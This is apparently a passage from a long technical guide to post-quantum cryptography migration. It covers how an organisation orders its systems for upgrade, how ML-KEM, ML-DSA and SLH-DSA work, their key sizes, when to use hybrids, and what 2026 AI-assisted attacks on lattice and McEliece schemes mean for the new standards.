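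The main argument for a full assessment is that organizations differ. The Dutch cyber security centre, NCSC-NL, says urgency depends on an organization's risk profile and how much risk it is willing to accept, and it advises every organization to do its own analysis. A hospital and a newspaper may run identical web servers and reasonably upgrade them in a different order. Scoring is also the method most likely to find a forgotten archive, because someone has to ask each department what it stores. Written scores also help explain the order later to an auditor or to a department that has to wait.

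Assessing every system takes time because staff need to interview each system's owners. The results can also look more exact than they are, because most scores begin as somebody's opinion. SafeLogic's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Practice* warns that waiting to complete every assessment often leads to inertia. SafeLogic sells cryptographic software and benefits when customers act sooner, but the federal inventories are still incomplete after more than three years, which gives the warning some support.

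*A structured approach to the quantum safe transformation*, an IBM presentation (Katsigianni, 2025), describes a faster way to score. It recommends setting the first priorities by how critical each whole IT service, such as payroll, is to the business. Many companies already have this information from planning for outages. The team looks for urgent work among the critical connections to the outside world, and needs details of servers and software libraries only when it is ready to change them. This could reduce thousands of rows to a few dozen. The team should also ask about secrecy, because a service that the business could do without for a week may still hold old data that must stay secret for decades.

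### Meta's classes

Meta's published framework sorts applications by the kind of attack they face, and the inventory already contains most of the information it needs.

- High priority covers every application that uses quantum-vulnerable encryption or key exchange, since an attacker can begin by recording data today. Meta separates applications that can move immediately from those that must wait for a standard, new hardware or mature software.
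- Medium priority covers quantum-vulnerable signatures, which an attacker can forge only once a quantum computer exists. Applications that are hard to update, such as those with public keys built into hardware, rank above those that an ordinary software update can fix.
- Low priority covers symmetric cryptography with keys that are too short, because Grover's algorithm would need enormous resources to attack it.

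An engineer can classify a system in minutes without estimating *Z* or the value of the data. Separating ready applications from blocked ones is particularly useful to a team in a hurry, which can upgrade the ready ones while asking suppliers about the others.

But the classes do not account for the data's value. The company's temperature sensor uses a vulnerable key exchange, so it ranks as high priority, above the code-signing root. Meta's rule also holds only if the attack needs a quantum computer. If someone can already forge signatures on ordinary hardware, there is no reason to put signatures in a lower class, and the systems that are hard to update become the most worrying. An organization that adopts the framework after the December warning should add a column for harm and be ready to raise the priority of signatures.

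Meta also defines five levels of progress, which are useful for systems that cannot move yet. At the first level, a team does not know about the threat. At the second, it assesses the work; at the third, it has built a solution but not switched it on; at the fourth, it applies all the protection available where no complete solution exists; and at the fifth, it runs with full protection. A team can choose a different target for each system, so the company might take its archive to full protection while only assessing the sensor. Meta considers the third level a poor place to stop because a solution that is switched off protects nothing, although having one ready lets a team respond faster to bad news about the threat.

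### Starting with TLS

Michael Osborne proposes a much simpler order in the title of an article that NIST's FAQ links to: "Start with TLS and ignore almost everything else for now". He is the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, the company's post-quantum business. According to SICW's *Speaker*, a conference biography, his work includes algorithms that NIST has selected, and he advises national security agencies on the transition. His advice therefore deserves attention, even though it seems to skip most of the planning that other guides recommend.

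TLS is a good place to start because it protects websites, mobile apps and many connections between servers, so one kind of change covers a large share of the traffic that somebody could be recording. An organization can also find its public TLS servers in a day, without a complete inventory. The NSA also suggested starting with TLS. *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* (2026) quotes its advice that upgrading to TLS 1.3 "often delivers immediate risk reduction". The upgrade alone does not add ML-KEM, but it removes an obstacle to adding it.

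Another argument for concentrating on one layer is that organizations often encrypt data several times, for instance when a TLS connection runs inside a VPN. *Pick One Layer* cites research from the network company Cisco showing that one quantum-safe layer can be enough to keep the contents secret, even if every other layer is vulnerable. A company could leave its VPN on P-256 for another year if all the sensitive traffic inside it used TLS with ML-KEM. But the quantum-safe layer has to cover the whole route. If TLS ends at a gateway and the data continues to another building through the VPN alone, an eavesdropper on that stretch only needs to break P-256 to read it.

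Experience on the public web supports moving TLS first, at least for key establishment. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) measured one million public HTTPS endpoints from eleven places around the world, in three rounds between July 2025 and March 2026. One hybrid method dominated, which suggests that ordinary site owners have few technical decisions to make. Website authentication had made less progress, which *Communications of the ACM* summarized in the headline "Post-Quantum TLS Finished the Easy Half". Starting with TLS therefore means starting with its key establishment and replacing the signatures later.

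The main danger is that a temporary delay becomes permanent. Encryption Consulting lists migrating busy systems first and leaving long-lived archives for later as a common mistake. Busy systems are more noticeable, but a backup tape may contain more valuable data than a year of web traffic.

According to NVISO's *The Road to Post-Quantum Readiness Part 2 of 2* (2026), cloud providers do not secure a customer's entire environment, and following one record through the business can reveal the gaps. *Planning a Post-Quantum Migration for Enterprise Java* (Eisele, 2026) describes an employee who adds a dependent in a benefits portal. The browser sends the change to a public server, and that evening another program sends the record to the insurer. The record must stay confidential for ten years. One team manages the browser connection, while the format of the insurer's file is a separate decision.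 If that team adds ML-KEM and reports that the portal is post-quantum, the evening file and the insurer's archive may still depend on RSA.

### Choosing a method under time pressure

The three methods would treat the company's four systems quite differently:

| System | Full risk scoring | Meta's classes | TLS first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Low to medium: short-lived data, open to the internet | High for key exchange, medium for signatures | Now |
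| Health archive | Highest: 25 years of secrecy | High, but waiting for the cloud provider | Later, except for the upload |
| Code-signing root | High: a forgery would reach every clinic | Medium, near the top because it is hard to replace | Later |
| Temperature sensor | Lowest | High for key exchange | Now, because it uses TLS |

Scoring gives the most sensible order for these systems but takes the longest. The other two methods rank the sensor too high and the code-signing root too low. For most organizations, though, a few unnecessary sensor upgrades would do less harm than spending a year on assessment.

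An organization responding to the December warning can begin with TLS without accepting the rest of Osborne's advice. It should turn on hybrid key establishment wherever an ordinary update provides it, starting with connections that carry sensitive data across the internet. At the same time, it should look for stores of data that must stay secret beyond 2030 and products that check signatures with a key nobody can replace, because a TLS project is most likely to miss these two kinds of system. Talking to records managers and product engineers will help more with this search than running scanners. A large organization can then use scoring to rank the remaining systems, where the order is less obvious and a delay of a few months matters less.

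For the appointment-software company, this means upgrading the website in December and asking the cloud provider whether its upload connection and key service support ML-KEM. The release manager should begin designing an update program that can accept a new key, since every copy sold before it is ready adds to the number that can't. If the clinics' contract no longer requires the company to keep the old tapes, the company can destroy them, which takes less time than any migration.

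## Choosing among the NIST algorithms

The appointment-software company now knows which systems to move first, but it still has to choose an algorithm for each job. Of the three standards, only ML-KEM is for key establishment, so there the company only has to choose a size and decide whether to combine it with an elliptic curve. For signatures, it can use ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. When it published the standards, NIST (2024) intended ML-DSA as the main signature algorithm and SLH-DSA as a backup in case ML-DSA proved vulnerable.

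### How ML-KEM establishes a key

ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism. One side sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a secret and send it back, whereas in the elliptic-curve exchange both sides contribute a secret number. The encryption relies on a problem called learning with errors, which involves solving linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong.

A toy version needs only two unknowns. Suppose every calculation keeps just the last two digits, so that 211 becomes 11, and −49 becomes 51 because negative results go up by 100. The browser chooses the secret numbers *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, picks random coefficients for two equations and works out the right-hand sides. It then adds 1 to the first result and subtracts 1 from the second:

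- 23*a* + 71*b* = 11, published as 12
- 58*a* + 37*b* = 48, published as 47

Anyone who knew the correct values, 11 and 48, could find *a* and *b* with school algebra. With the published values, the same algebra gives *a* = 79 and *b* = 45, because it also multiplies the small errors in those values.

The server can use the published equations to send the browser one secret bit:

1. It doubles the first equation and adds the second, which gives 4*a* + 79*b* ≈ 71.
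2. It changes each number by a small error of its own, giving 5, 78 and 72.
3. To send a 1, it adds 50 to the last number, and 122 becomes 22. To send a 0, it would leave the 72 alone.
4. The browser receives 5, 78 and 22. It calculates 5 × 3 + 78 × 2 = 234 − 63 = 171, or 71, and subtracts this from 22 to get 51. That is close to 50, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the result would have been 1, which is close to 0.

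The errors in the toy example add up to only 1, and the browser would misread the bit only if they reached about 25. An eavesdropper could still break the toy by trying all 10,000 pairs of secret numbers. ML-KEM-768, the middle size, has 768 secret numbers and sends 256 bits at once. The best known attacks treat the problem as a search for a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys short, ML-KEM arranges the coefficients in square blocks in which one column determines all the others. Cryptographers watch this "module" structure closely because a regular pattern might help an attacker.

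FIPS 203, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, builds three operations on this encryption:

1. Key generation: the browser chooses its secret numbers, computes the noisy equations and sends them to the server as the encapsulation key. It keeps the secret numbers in the decapsulation key.
2. Encapsulation: the server picks 256 random bits and hashes them with the browser's key. The hash gives it the shared key and the random choices it needs for the encryption. It then encrypts the 256 bits and sends the ciphertext.
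3. Decapsulation: the browser decrypts the bits and repeats the server's hash, which gives it the same shared key. It also encrypts the bits again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received.

If the two ciphertexts differ, the browser continues with a useless, random-looking key and gives no sign of what went wrong. Without this comparison, an attacker could send slightly altered ciphertexts and learn about the secret numbers from the ones that failed. NIST therefore forbids using the inner encryption on its own. An exchange can also fail without any tampering if the errors add up to too large a total, but for ML-KEM-768 the probability is about 2^−165.

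### How ML-DSA signs

ML-DSA relies on closely related equations. The private key contains small secret numbers, and the public key contains noisy equations that they nearly satisfy. In simplified form, FIPS 204, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, has the signer do the following:

1. Choose fresh random numbers as a mask, put them into the equations and round the result.
2. Hash the rounded result together with the message. The hash determines a "challenge", which the signer cannot choose freely.
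3. Multiply the secret numbers by the challenge, add the mask, and publish the sum with the challenge.

The verifier puts the sum into the public equations and removes the part that comes from the challenge. This should give back the rounded result from the first step, so hashing it with the message should produce the same challenge. The verifier also checks that the numbers in the sum are small. Without the private key, a forger would have to find small numbers that produce a matching challenge, which is a hard lattice problem.

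An ML-DSA signer adds a random mask to a contribution from the secret key, and the published sum must not reveal the secret. Suppose the mask lies between −100 and 100 and the secret contributes between −5 and 5. A sum of 103 would reveal that the secret contributed at least 3. The signer therefore publishes only sums from −95 to 95, which are equally likely whatever the secret is, and otherwise starts again with a new mask. ML-DSA needs between 3.85 and 5.1 attempts on average, depending on the parameter set, but the number varies, so some signatures take noticeably longer than others. An engineer testing a slow smart card should therefore time many signatures.

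### How SLH-DSA signs with hash functions alone

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. FIPS 205, NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard*, specifies signatures whose security depends on no mathematical assumption except that hash functions are hard to reverse.

Its basic component can sign one digit from 0 to 15. The signer takes a secret value, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the final result. To sign the digit 6, the signer reveals the value after six hashes, and the verifier hashes it nine more times and checks that the result matches the published one. A forger could hash the revealed value once more to sign a 7, though not reverse a hash to sign a 5. To prevent forgeries of higher digits, the signer also signs a checksum that goes down whenever a digit goes up,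 so the forger would have to reverse a hash to sign the new checksum.

A key of this kind is safe for only one message, so SLH-DSA joins many of them in a tree of hashes with a single value at the top. The trees form 7 to 22 layers, and the keys in each layer sign the top values of the trees in the layer below. At the bottom, a related scheme signs the message. A hash of the message selects one of at least 2^63 bottom keys, so the signer does not have to record which keys it has used. The public key contains only a seed and the value at the top of the highest tree, but each signature includes values from every layer, which makes it long.

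SLH-DSA would remain secure after a breakthrough against lattices. A general breakthrough against hash functions would make it insecure, but would probably weaken ML-KEM and ML-DSA too, since both use hash functions internally.

### Sizes in bytes

The first table compares the options for key establishment. For an elliptic curve, the last column gives the size of the server's public key, which takes the place of a ciphertext.

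| Key establishment | Security category | Public key | Private key | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 1 | 800 | 1,632 | 768 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 1,184 | 2,400 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 5 | 1,568 | 3,168 | 1,568 |
| RSA-3072 | None | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| P-256 | None | 64 | 32 | 64 |

Each size of the signature algorithm SLH-DSA comes in an "s" version, which has smaller signatures, and an "f" version, which signs faster. Both versions are available with either of two hash function families.

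| Signatures | Security category | Public key | Private key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 2 | 1,312 | 2,560 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3 | 1,952 | 4,032 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 5 | 2,592 | 4,896 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 1 | 32 | 64 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 1 | 32 | 64 | 17,088 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 3 | 48 | 96 | 16,224 |
| SLH-DSA-192f | 3 | 48 | 96 | 35,664 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 5 | 64 | 128 | 29,792 |
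| SLH-DSA-256f | 5 | 64 | 128 | 49,856 |
| RSA-3072 | None | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| P-256 | None | 64 | 32 | 64 |

Engineers should take these numbers from the standards, because even official summaries contain errors. OMB's June memorandum gives the size of ML-DSA signatures as about 1 to 2 KB, but they range from 2,420 to 4,627 bytes. Slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026), who co-wrote IR 8547, list 4,595 bytes for ML-DSA-87, apparently from the algorithm's earlier version, Dilithium. A database field of that length would be 32 bytes too short. The slides also give a P-256 signature as 256 bytes, although it consists of two 32-byte numbers. Programmers should also check the standards' errata, because NIST has identified one issue in FIPS 203 that it will correct and lists several minor ones in FIPS 204.

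The sizes matter most where many signatures are sent together. A typical website sends two certificates, each with a public key and a signature, and then signs the connection. Those two keys and three signatures take 320 bytes with P-256, 9,884 with ML-DSA-44, and 23,632 with SLH-DSA-128s. Either of the larger totals is a burden on a short web visit but hardly noticeable in a 50-megabyte software update.

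### What the security categories measure

NIST defines each category by comparing an attack on the algorithm with a search that cryptographers already understand. Breaking a category 1 algorithm should take at least as many resources as finding a 128-bit AES key by trial and error. Category 3 uses a 192-bit AES key for the comparison, and category 5 uses a 256-bit key. Category 2 instead uses the search for two inputs with the same 256-bit hash.

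NIST avoids a single figure such as "128 bits of security" because how hard an attack is depends on the assumed computer. A quantum computer that runs for a week and a large cluster of ordinary machines have different strengths. NIST's security categories instead rely on comparisons that are meant to hold for any realistic computer. RSA and elliptic curves have no category because Shor's quantum algorithm would break them at any practical size. P-256 and ML-KEM-512 are therefore roughly comparable only against ordinary computers, and only if the rumours about P-256 are wrong.

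The security categories are unproven claims based on the best known attacks. A higher category gives more protection against gradual improvements in attacks, but it might not help if someone found a fundamentally better method.

### Which size to choose

NIST recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default because it offers a large security margin with reasonable performance. In the same part of FIPS 203, NIST advises using the strongest possible size when first protecting data, which would mean ML-KEM-1024. Moving from 768 to 1024 adds 384 bytes in one direction and 480 in the other, which helps reconcile the two pieces of advice. The extra bytes on every connection may matter for a busy website, and its visitors' browsers may not offer the larger size anyway.

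ML-KEM-1024, however, is the better choice for the appointment company's backup archive if the cloud provider supports it. The patient records must stay secret for 25 years, and the archive needs only one ciphertext for each AES key, so a few hundred extra bytes make no practical difference. ML-KEM-512 makes sense mainly for small devices that cannot handle the larger messages.

FIPS 204 has no recommended default for signatures. ML-DSA-44 suits short-lived certificates, where size matters and the owner can replace the key within months. ML-DSA-65 is a sensible middle choice for an organization's own certificates. ML-DSA-87 signatures are 1,318 bytes longer than ML-DSA-65 signatures, which is usually acceptable for a root that has to last for many years.

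CNSA 2.0 requires owners of national security systems to use the largest sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A supplier planning to build only those sizes for all its customers should first check that its civilian customers' software accepts them.

### ML-DSA or SLH-DSA

ML-DSA is the better choice for most purposes. It signs and verifies quickly, its signatures are smaller, and software support is likely to arrive sooner. If someone finds a weakness in it, an organization that can replace its keys can move to another algorithm.

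SLH-DSA is most useful where nobody can replace the key. The hospital scanner with a public key in read-only memory may have to trust that key until 2042, so its manufacturer has good reason to prefer an algorithm that does not depend on lattices. The public key takes up only 32 bytes of that memory. Signing is slow, requiring 2.2 million hash calculations per signature in the smallest version, according to a NIST presentation. That is fast enough for a manufacturer that releases an update once a month, but too slow for a server that signs thousands of logins a minute.

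NIST wants to make SLH-DSA more practical for signing software, firmware and certificates. In April 2026, *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposed six more versions with smaller signatures and faster verification. In exchange, each key may sign at most 2^24 (about 16.8 million) messages. A company that signed one update every minute would take almost 32 years to reach the limit, while a server making 1,000 signatures a second would take under five hours. The network equipment maker Ericsson wrote in *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD* (2026) that the limit was no problem for many uses. A manufacturer should wait for NIST to finish the draft before building one of these versions into hardware.

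NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards* (2024) notes that NIST also approves an older alternative to SLH-DSA, stateful hash-based signatures, of which the two main kinds are LMS and XMSS. Their signatures are shorter than SLH-DSA's, but the signer must keep an exact record of which one-time keys it has used. If an administrator restores the signing machine from yesterday's backup, it may use a key twice, and an attacker could then forge a signature. SLH-DSA needs no such record, and IETF's *SLH-DSA Signature Algorithm in CMS* (2024) calls it "much less fragile" for that reason. The NSA nevertheless accepts LMS and XMSS for software and firmware in national security systems, and has left SLH-DSA out of CNSA 2.0. A firmware supplier therefore cannot assume that one hash-based scheme will satisfy every customer.

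A hardware security module may be too slow to process a large file, so an application often hashes the file first and sends only the hash for signing. FIPS 204 includes a separate version of ML-DSA, called HashML-DSA, for this purpose. A signature made with one version will fail verification under the other, so the signer and verifier must use the same version. NIST generally prefers ordinary ML-DSA, which also works with common document formats such as CMS, in which the application hashes the content and then signs that hash with some other details.

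### Whether to use a hybrid

An attacker has to break both the elliptic curve and ML-KEM to read traffic protected by a hybrid key exchange. In a hybrid signature, the signer signs the same data with an old and a new algorithm, and the verifier must check both signatures.

The US agencies all permit hybrids, with different degrees of enthusiasm:

- NIST leaves the choice to each organization. According to NIST, its guidance on key encapsulation, SP 800-227, offers a safe way to build a hybrid for those who want one. Ivezic reports that the final IR 8547 also confirms that products with a hybrid key exchange can pass the government's tests for cryptographic modules.
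- OMB lets agencies decide according to their own risks and technical needs. It calls a hybrid "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and wants a thorough evaluation first.
- The NSA, as mentioned earlier, now accepts hybrids for key exchange where necessary.

The best argument for a hybrid key exchange is that ML-KEM is new. Cryptographers have studied elliptic curves for decades longer, and November's AI results are a reminder that lattice attacks can improve. New software also contains mistakes. Even if the mathematics is sound, a program can leak its key through its timing or power use. Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026), in *CRYPTREC*, examined such leaks as part of their evaluation of ML-KEM for the Japanese government's cryptography project. If the ML-KEM half fails, a working elliptic-curve exchange still protects the traffic from attackers without a quantum computer.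 With P-256, the hybrid adds only 64 bytes in each direction.

The argument against hybrids is that two algorithms need more code, settings and testing, and the organization may have to migrate again later to remove the old one. ML-KEM is also designed to stay secure against an attacker who submits altered ciphertexts, but NIST warns in FIPS 203 that a scheme combining ML-KEM's secret with another algorithm's might lose this protection. Organizations should therefore use a standard hybrid from a maintained library and never design their own.

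The December warning affects how much security a hybrid adds to ML-KEM. If the rumoured attack on 256-bit curves is real, the elliptic-curve half of a common hybrid is weaker than its designers intended. Traffic would still be at least as safe as with ML-KEM alone, provided the product combines the two correctly. An organization that wants a stronger elliptic-curve half could use P-384.

The case for using a hybrid for key exchange is convincing, mainly because most organizations already use software that includes the added complexity. Han's server test showed that refusing the hybrid can leave visitors without ML-KEM.

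The case for hybrids is weaker for signatures. Breaking a signature algorithm later does not endanger past connections, so an organization can replace ML-DSA if it fails, as long as it can change the keys. A hybrid also adds no protection if a verifier accepts either signature instead of requiring both, because a forger then needs to break only the weaker algorithm.

Combining signatures can also remove a protection that ML-DSA has by itself. An attacker who has a valid ML-DSA signature should be unable to make even a second valid signature for the same message. With ECDSA, the elliptic-curve scheme, anyone can turn one valid signature into another by changing the sign of one of its two numbers. An attacker could therefore create a new valid hybrid signature by altering the ECDSA half and leaving the ML-DSA half alone. The message stays the same, but a system that recognizes duplicate payments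 by their signatures might process the same payment twice.

In a 2025 discussion on a NIST mailing list, *SP 800-227 is published*, John Mattsson wanted NIST to stop permitting such hybrids after 2035. Bas Westerbaan replied that a signer could prevent the alteration by adding a third, one-time signature over the first two. This would work, but it complicates a simple pair of signatures. Most organizations would do better to use ML-DSA alone where they can replace the key and SLH-DSA where they cannot.

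### Choices for four typical uses

These are starting points for organizations with no stricter rule to follow. A supplier's product may not yet support the preferred option, especially for signatures.

| Use | Key establishment | Signatures | Hybrid | In a national security system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | ML-KEM-768 now | Post-quantum certificates once browsers and certification authorities support them | Yes, for key establishment | ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 |
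| VPN | ML-KEM-768, or ML-KEM-1024 if the data must stay secret for decades | ML-DSA-65 once the supplier supports it | Yes, for key establishment | ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 |
| Firmware signing | Not needed | SLH-DSA-128s if nobody can replace the key in the device; otherwise ML-DSA-65 | No | ML-DSA-87, LMS or XMSS |
| Document signing | Not needed | ML-DSA-65, or SLH-DSA-192s for records that nobody will be able to sign again | Only if a recipient requires it | ML-DSA-87 |

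## What the AI findings mean for the new standards

Most of these choices depend on ML-KEM or ML-DSA, which both rest on module lattices, the structures that Anthropic's AI attacked in November. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters article of 30 November, which reported that the result had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards. Two days later, as *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes, large technology companies joined the NSA in urging a faster move to them, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) made a similar recommendation on 3 December. Whether a faster move is reasonable, given that the algorithms have just lost some of their makers' and users' confidence, depends on how much work the new attack needs and how much work it takes to break the algorithms being replaced.

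### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. It applies to lattices built over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which include those in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An element of such a ring is a list of *n* numbers, where *n* is a power of two. Multiplying by the ring's basic unit moves every number one place to the right and returns the last number to the front with its sign changed, so (5, 8, 2, 3) becomes (−3, 5, 8, 2). In ML-KEM, *n* is 256, and this rule produces the other columns of each block from a single column.

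The same rule gives the lattice a symmetry that a random one lacks, and Anthropic's algorithm exploits it. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the most practical earlier attacks ignored the symmetry and treated structured lattices like any others.

CIRG also said that Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, whose coefficients follow no such rule. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence for the systems that use them.

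Anthropic reports only that its own search found no better classical attack. In a footnote, the group mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much computation certain logic problems require. The group does not say how much computation the attacks would need at real key sizes.

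### How an attack can win on huge keys and lose on real ones

Cryptographers often describe an attack by how its work grows with the size *n* of the problem. Work of *n*^3 grows polynomially, and doubling *n* multiplies it by 8. Work of 2^(*n*/2) grows exponentially, and doubling *n* squares it. Quasi-polynomial growth, such as *n*^(log *n*), lies between the two. With the logarithm to base 2, the exponent in this example rises slowly, from 8 when *n* is 256 to 10 when *n* is 1,024.

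The next table gives the number of steps for four invented attacks. The fourth column grows the same way as the third, but with an extra factor of 20 in the exponent.

| Size *n* | Polynomial: *n*^3 | Quasi-polynomial: *n*^(log *n*) | Quasi-polynomial: *n*^(20 log *n*) | Exponential: 2^(*n*/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^1,280 | 2^128 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^2,000 | 2^512 |
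| 4,096 | 2^36 | 2^144 | 2^2,880 | 2^2,048 |
| 8,192 | 2^39 | 2^169 | 2^3,380 | 2^4,096 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^5,120 | 2^32,768 |

The attack with the factor of 20 is far slower than the exponential one at *n* = 256, overtakes it somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192, and is far faster at 65,536. A mathematician can truthfully say that it beats the exponential attack, because the claim is about what happens as *n* keeps growing, but nobody needs a key large enough for it to be the faster attack.

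Anthropic's attack has the same difficulty. Leaving out minor factors, CIRG gives its running time as *n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*), where *k* is the lattice's rank, roughly the number of blocks, and "poly(*k*)" is some polynomial in *k*, which takes the place of the 20 in the table. The group found that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. For comparison, a computer that had carried out a trillion trillion operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 2^139. The attack needs vastly more computation than the earlier ones, which are already out of practical reach.

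The estimate is early, and the group used AI models to help optimize the attack and calculate the resources it would need. But the figure is so large that the attack would be impossible to run even if the estimate were very wrong.

The attack also gets harder with larger versions of ML-KEM, because they increase *k*, the number of blocks in each row, which is in the exponent. ML-KEM-512 has two blocks in each row, ML-KEM-768 has three and ML-KEM-1024 has four, while *n* stays at 256. If the polynomial were 5*k*^2, a formula made up for illustration, two blocks would give the 20 in the table and an attack of 2^1,280 steps, while four blocks would give 80 and 2^5,120 steps. This shows why the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Tsai quotes, thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the attack's dependence on rank.

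### Whether the attack will improve

CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but does not know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic could not extend the method into a practical threat, according to a BBC report that Tsai quotes secondhand.

Ordinary improvements would not make the attack practical. Making it a trillion times faster would lower the exponent by only about 40, leaving more than 2^960 operations. The exponent would have to be several times smaller, which would take a new mathematical idea, not just better programming.

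*Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) describes how broader claims against lattice problems have already failed. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for general lattice problems, but withdrew the claim that month after two researchers found an error. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed to have one for a related problem. Three researchers showed within days that his method could not work, though Simon has not withdrawn the claim.

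Anthropic's claim is narrower, and the review group reported no error in it after two weeks with the results. It also fits an older pattern of attacks that exploit the structure of lattices. Between 2014 and 2017, several groups used quantum algorithms to attack ideal lattices, the simplest relatives of module lattices. Those attacks found vectors much too long to threaten the kind of encryption in ML-KEM, but an organization should still allow for the possibility that structure will help attackers again.

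### HAWK, a candidate that failed

In July 2026, an AI-assisted attack ended the prospects of HAWK, a signature scheme that also used structured lattices. HAWK's lattice is the ordinary grid of whole-number points, disguised by a kind of rotation. The signer knows the rotation, and a forger has to find it or an equivalent one.

In May, NIST admitted HAWK to the third round of its competition for additional signature schemes. On 28 July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had recovered working signing keys from two test keys for HAWK-256, a small version, in a few hours on one server, without a quantum computer. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the estimated work needed to recover a HAWK-512 key fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108, a factor of about four trillion. For HAWK-1024, it fell from 2^288 to at most 2^182. Nobody could carry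 out either attack, but HAWK no longer offered the security its designers had promised.

The model built on a 2025 proof by two researchers that a suitable symmetry would cut the problem in half, though nobody then knew of one for HAWK. One of the AI agents rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026) puts the effort at 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, while four years of expert review had missed the weakness. HAWK's designers helped to verify the attack and then withdrew the scheme. Doubling the key sizes might have restored its security, but compactness was one of its main attractions.

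HAWK was only a candidate, so no agency had to use it or buy a product that contained it. NIST publishes candidates so that cryptographers can attack them before anyone depends on them. A standard has been through that process, and NIST has fixed its details and told agencies to use it. If ML-KEM failed in the same way, NIST would have to replace a mandatory standard, and suppliers and customers would have to change software already in browsers, servers and messaging apps.

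The attack on HAWK does not transfer to ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA, a third lattice standard that NIST is still preparing. It is still a reason to be cautious about relying on years of human review. ML-KEM has had more scrutiny than HAWK, but AI models capable of this kind of research have existed for only a small part of the time it has been under review.

### Classic McEliece and the safety of other families

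One response would be to avoid lattices. The best-known alternative for key establishment is Classic McEliece, a modern version of a system that Robert McEliece published in 1978. Its public key is a disguised error-correcting code. A sender adds errors to a codeword, and only someone who knows the code's hidden structure can remove them efficiently. Classic McEliece's smallest public key is 261,120 bytes, about 220 times the size of ML-KEM-768's. Supporters accepted that size because the system had resisted attack for almost fifty years.

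*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) presents a quasi-polynomial method for telling a McEliece public key from random data. The method runs on ordinary computers and applies to every size that NIST considered. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it would take an estimated 2^114 to 2^124 operations, compared with 2^151 to 2^287 for the standard way of decrypting a message without the key.

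Recognizing a key is a much weaker result than decrypting a message, and McEliece's designers had never claimed that the keys look random. The method would also need 13 to 380 exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Ghoshal and colleagues extended the method to decryption, but that version depends on unproved assumptions and is far from practical.

Other researchers soon tried to recover private keys, and Vedenev (2026) proposed one method in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*. Keyfactor reported that the cryptographer Daniel Apon had found this method remarkably inefficient, but Vedenev revised the work in October. The revised estimates range from about 2^90 to 2^99 operations, according to Fernandez. A separate analysis by Stephen Weis gives similar figures for one run of the main calculation, and up to 2^128 after accounting for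 its heavy memory use. Weis estimates that a run would take 7 to 420 years on specialized hardware, and some versions of the attack might need many runs. Both analyses rely on assumptions that researchers have tested only on small keys.

On 23 June, the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026) addressed a suggestion that such an attack would take 2^610 operations, and placed it in a long history of overenthusiastic papers. By 29 September, the BSI was advising against using Classic McEliece in new developments, although it still saw no practical attack on the sizes it had recommended.

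Moving away from lattice-based schemes therefore does not guarantee greater safety. If the McEliece estimates hold, the attack on that system is much closer to practical than Anthropic's attack and needs only ordinary computers. McEliece's age did not protect it either. Both results exploit algebraic structure, which suggests that the amount of structure in a scheme may matter as much as the family it belongs to.

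### The case for moving anyway

CIRG argues for continuing the migration mainly because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. The number of basic operations in Shor's algorithm grows polynomially, roughly in proportion to *n*^3 for an *n*-bit RSA key. For RSA-2048, that is 2^33, or about nine billion. Correcting the machine's errors adds a great deal of work, but the total is still far below 2^1,000. Anyone with a quantum computer able to run Anthropic's attack could have broken RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography long before.

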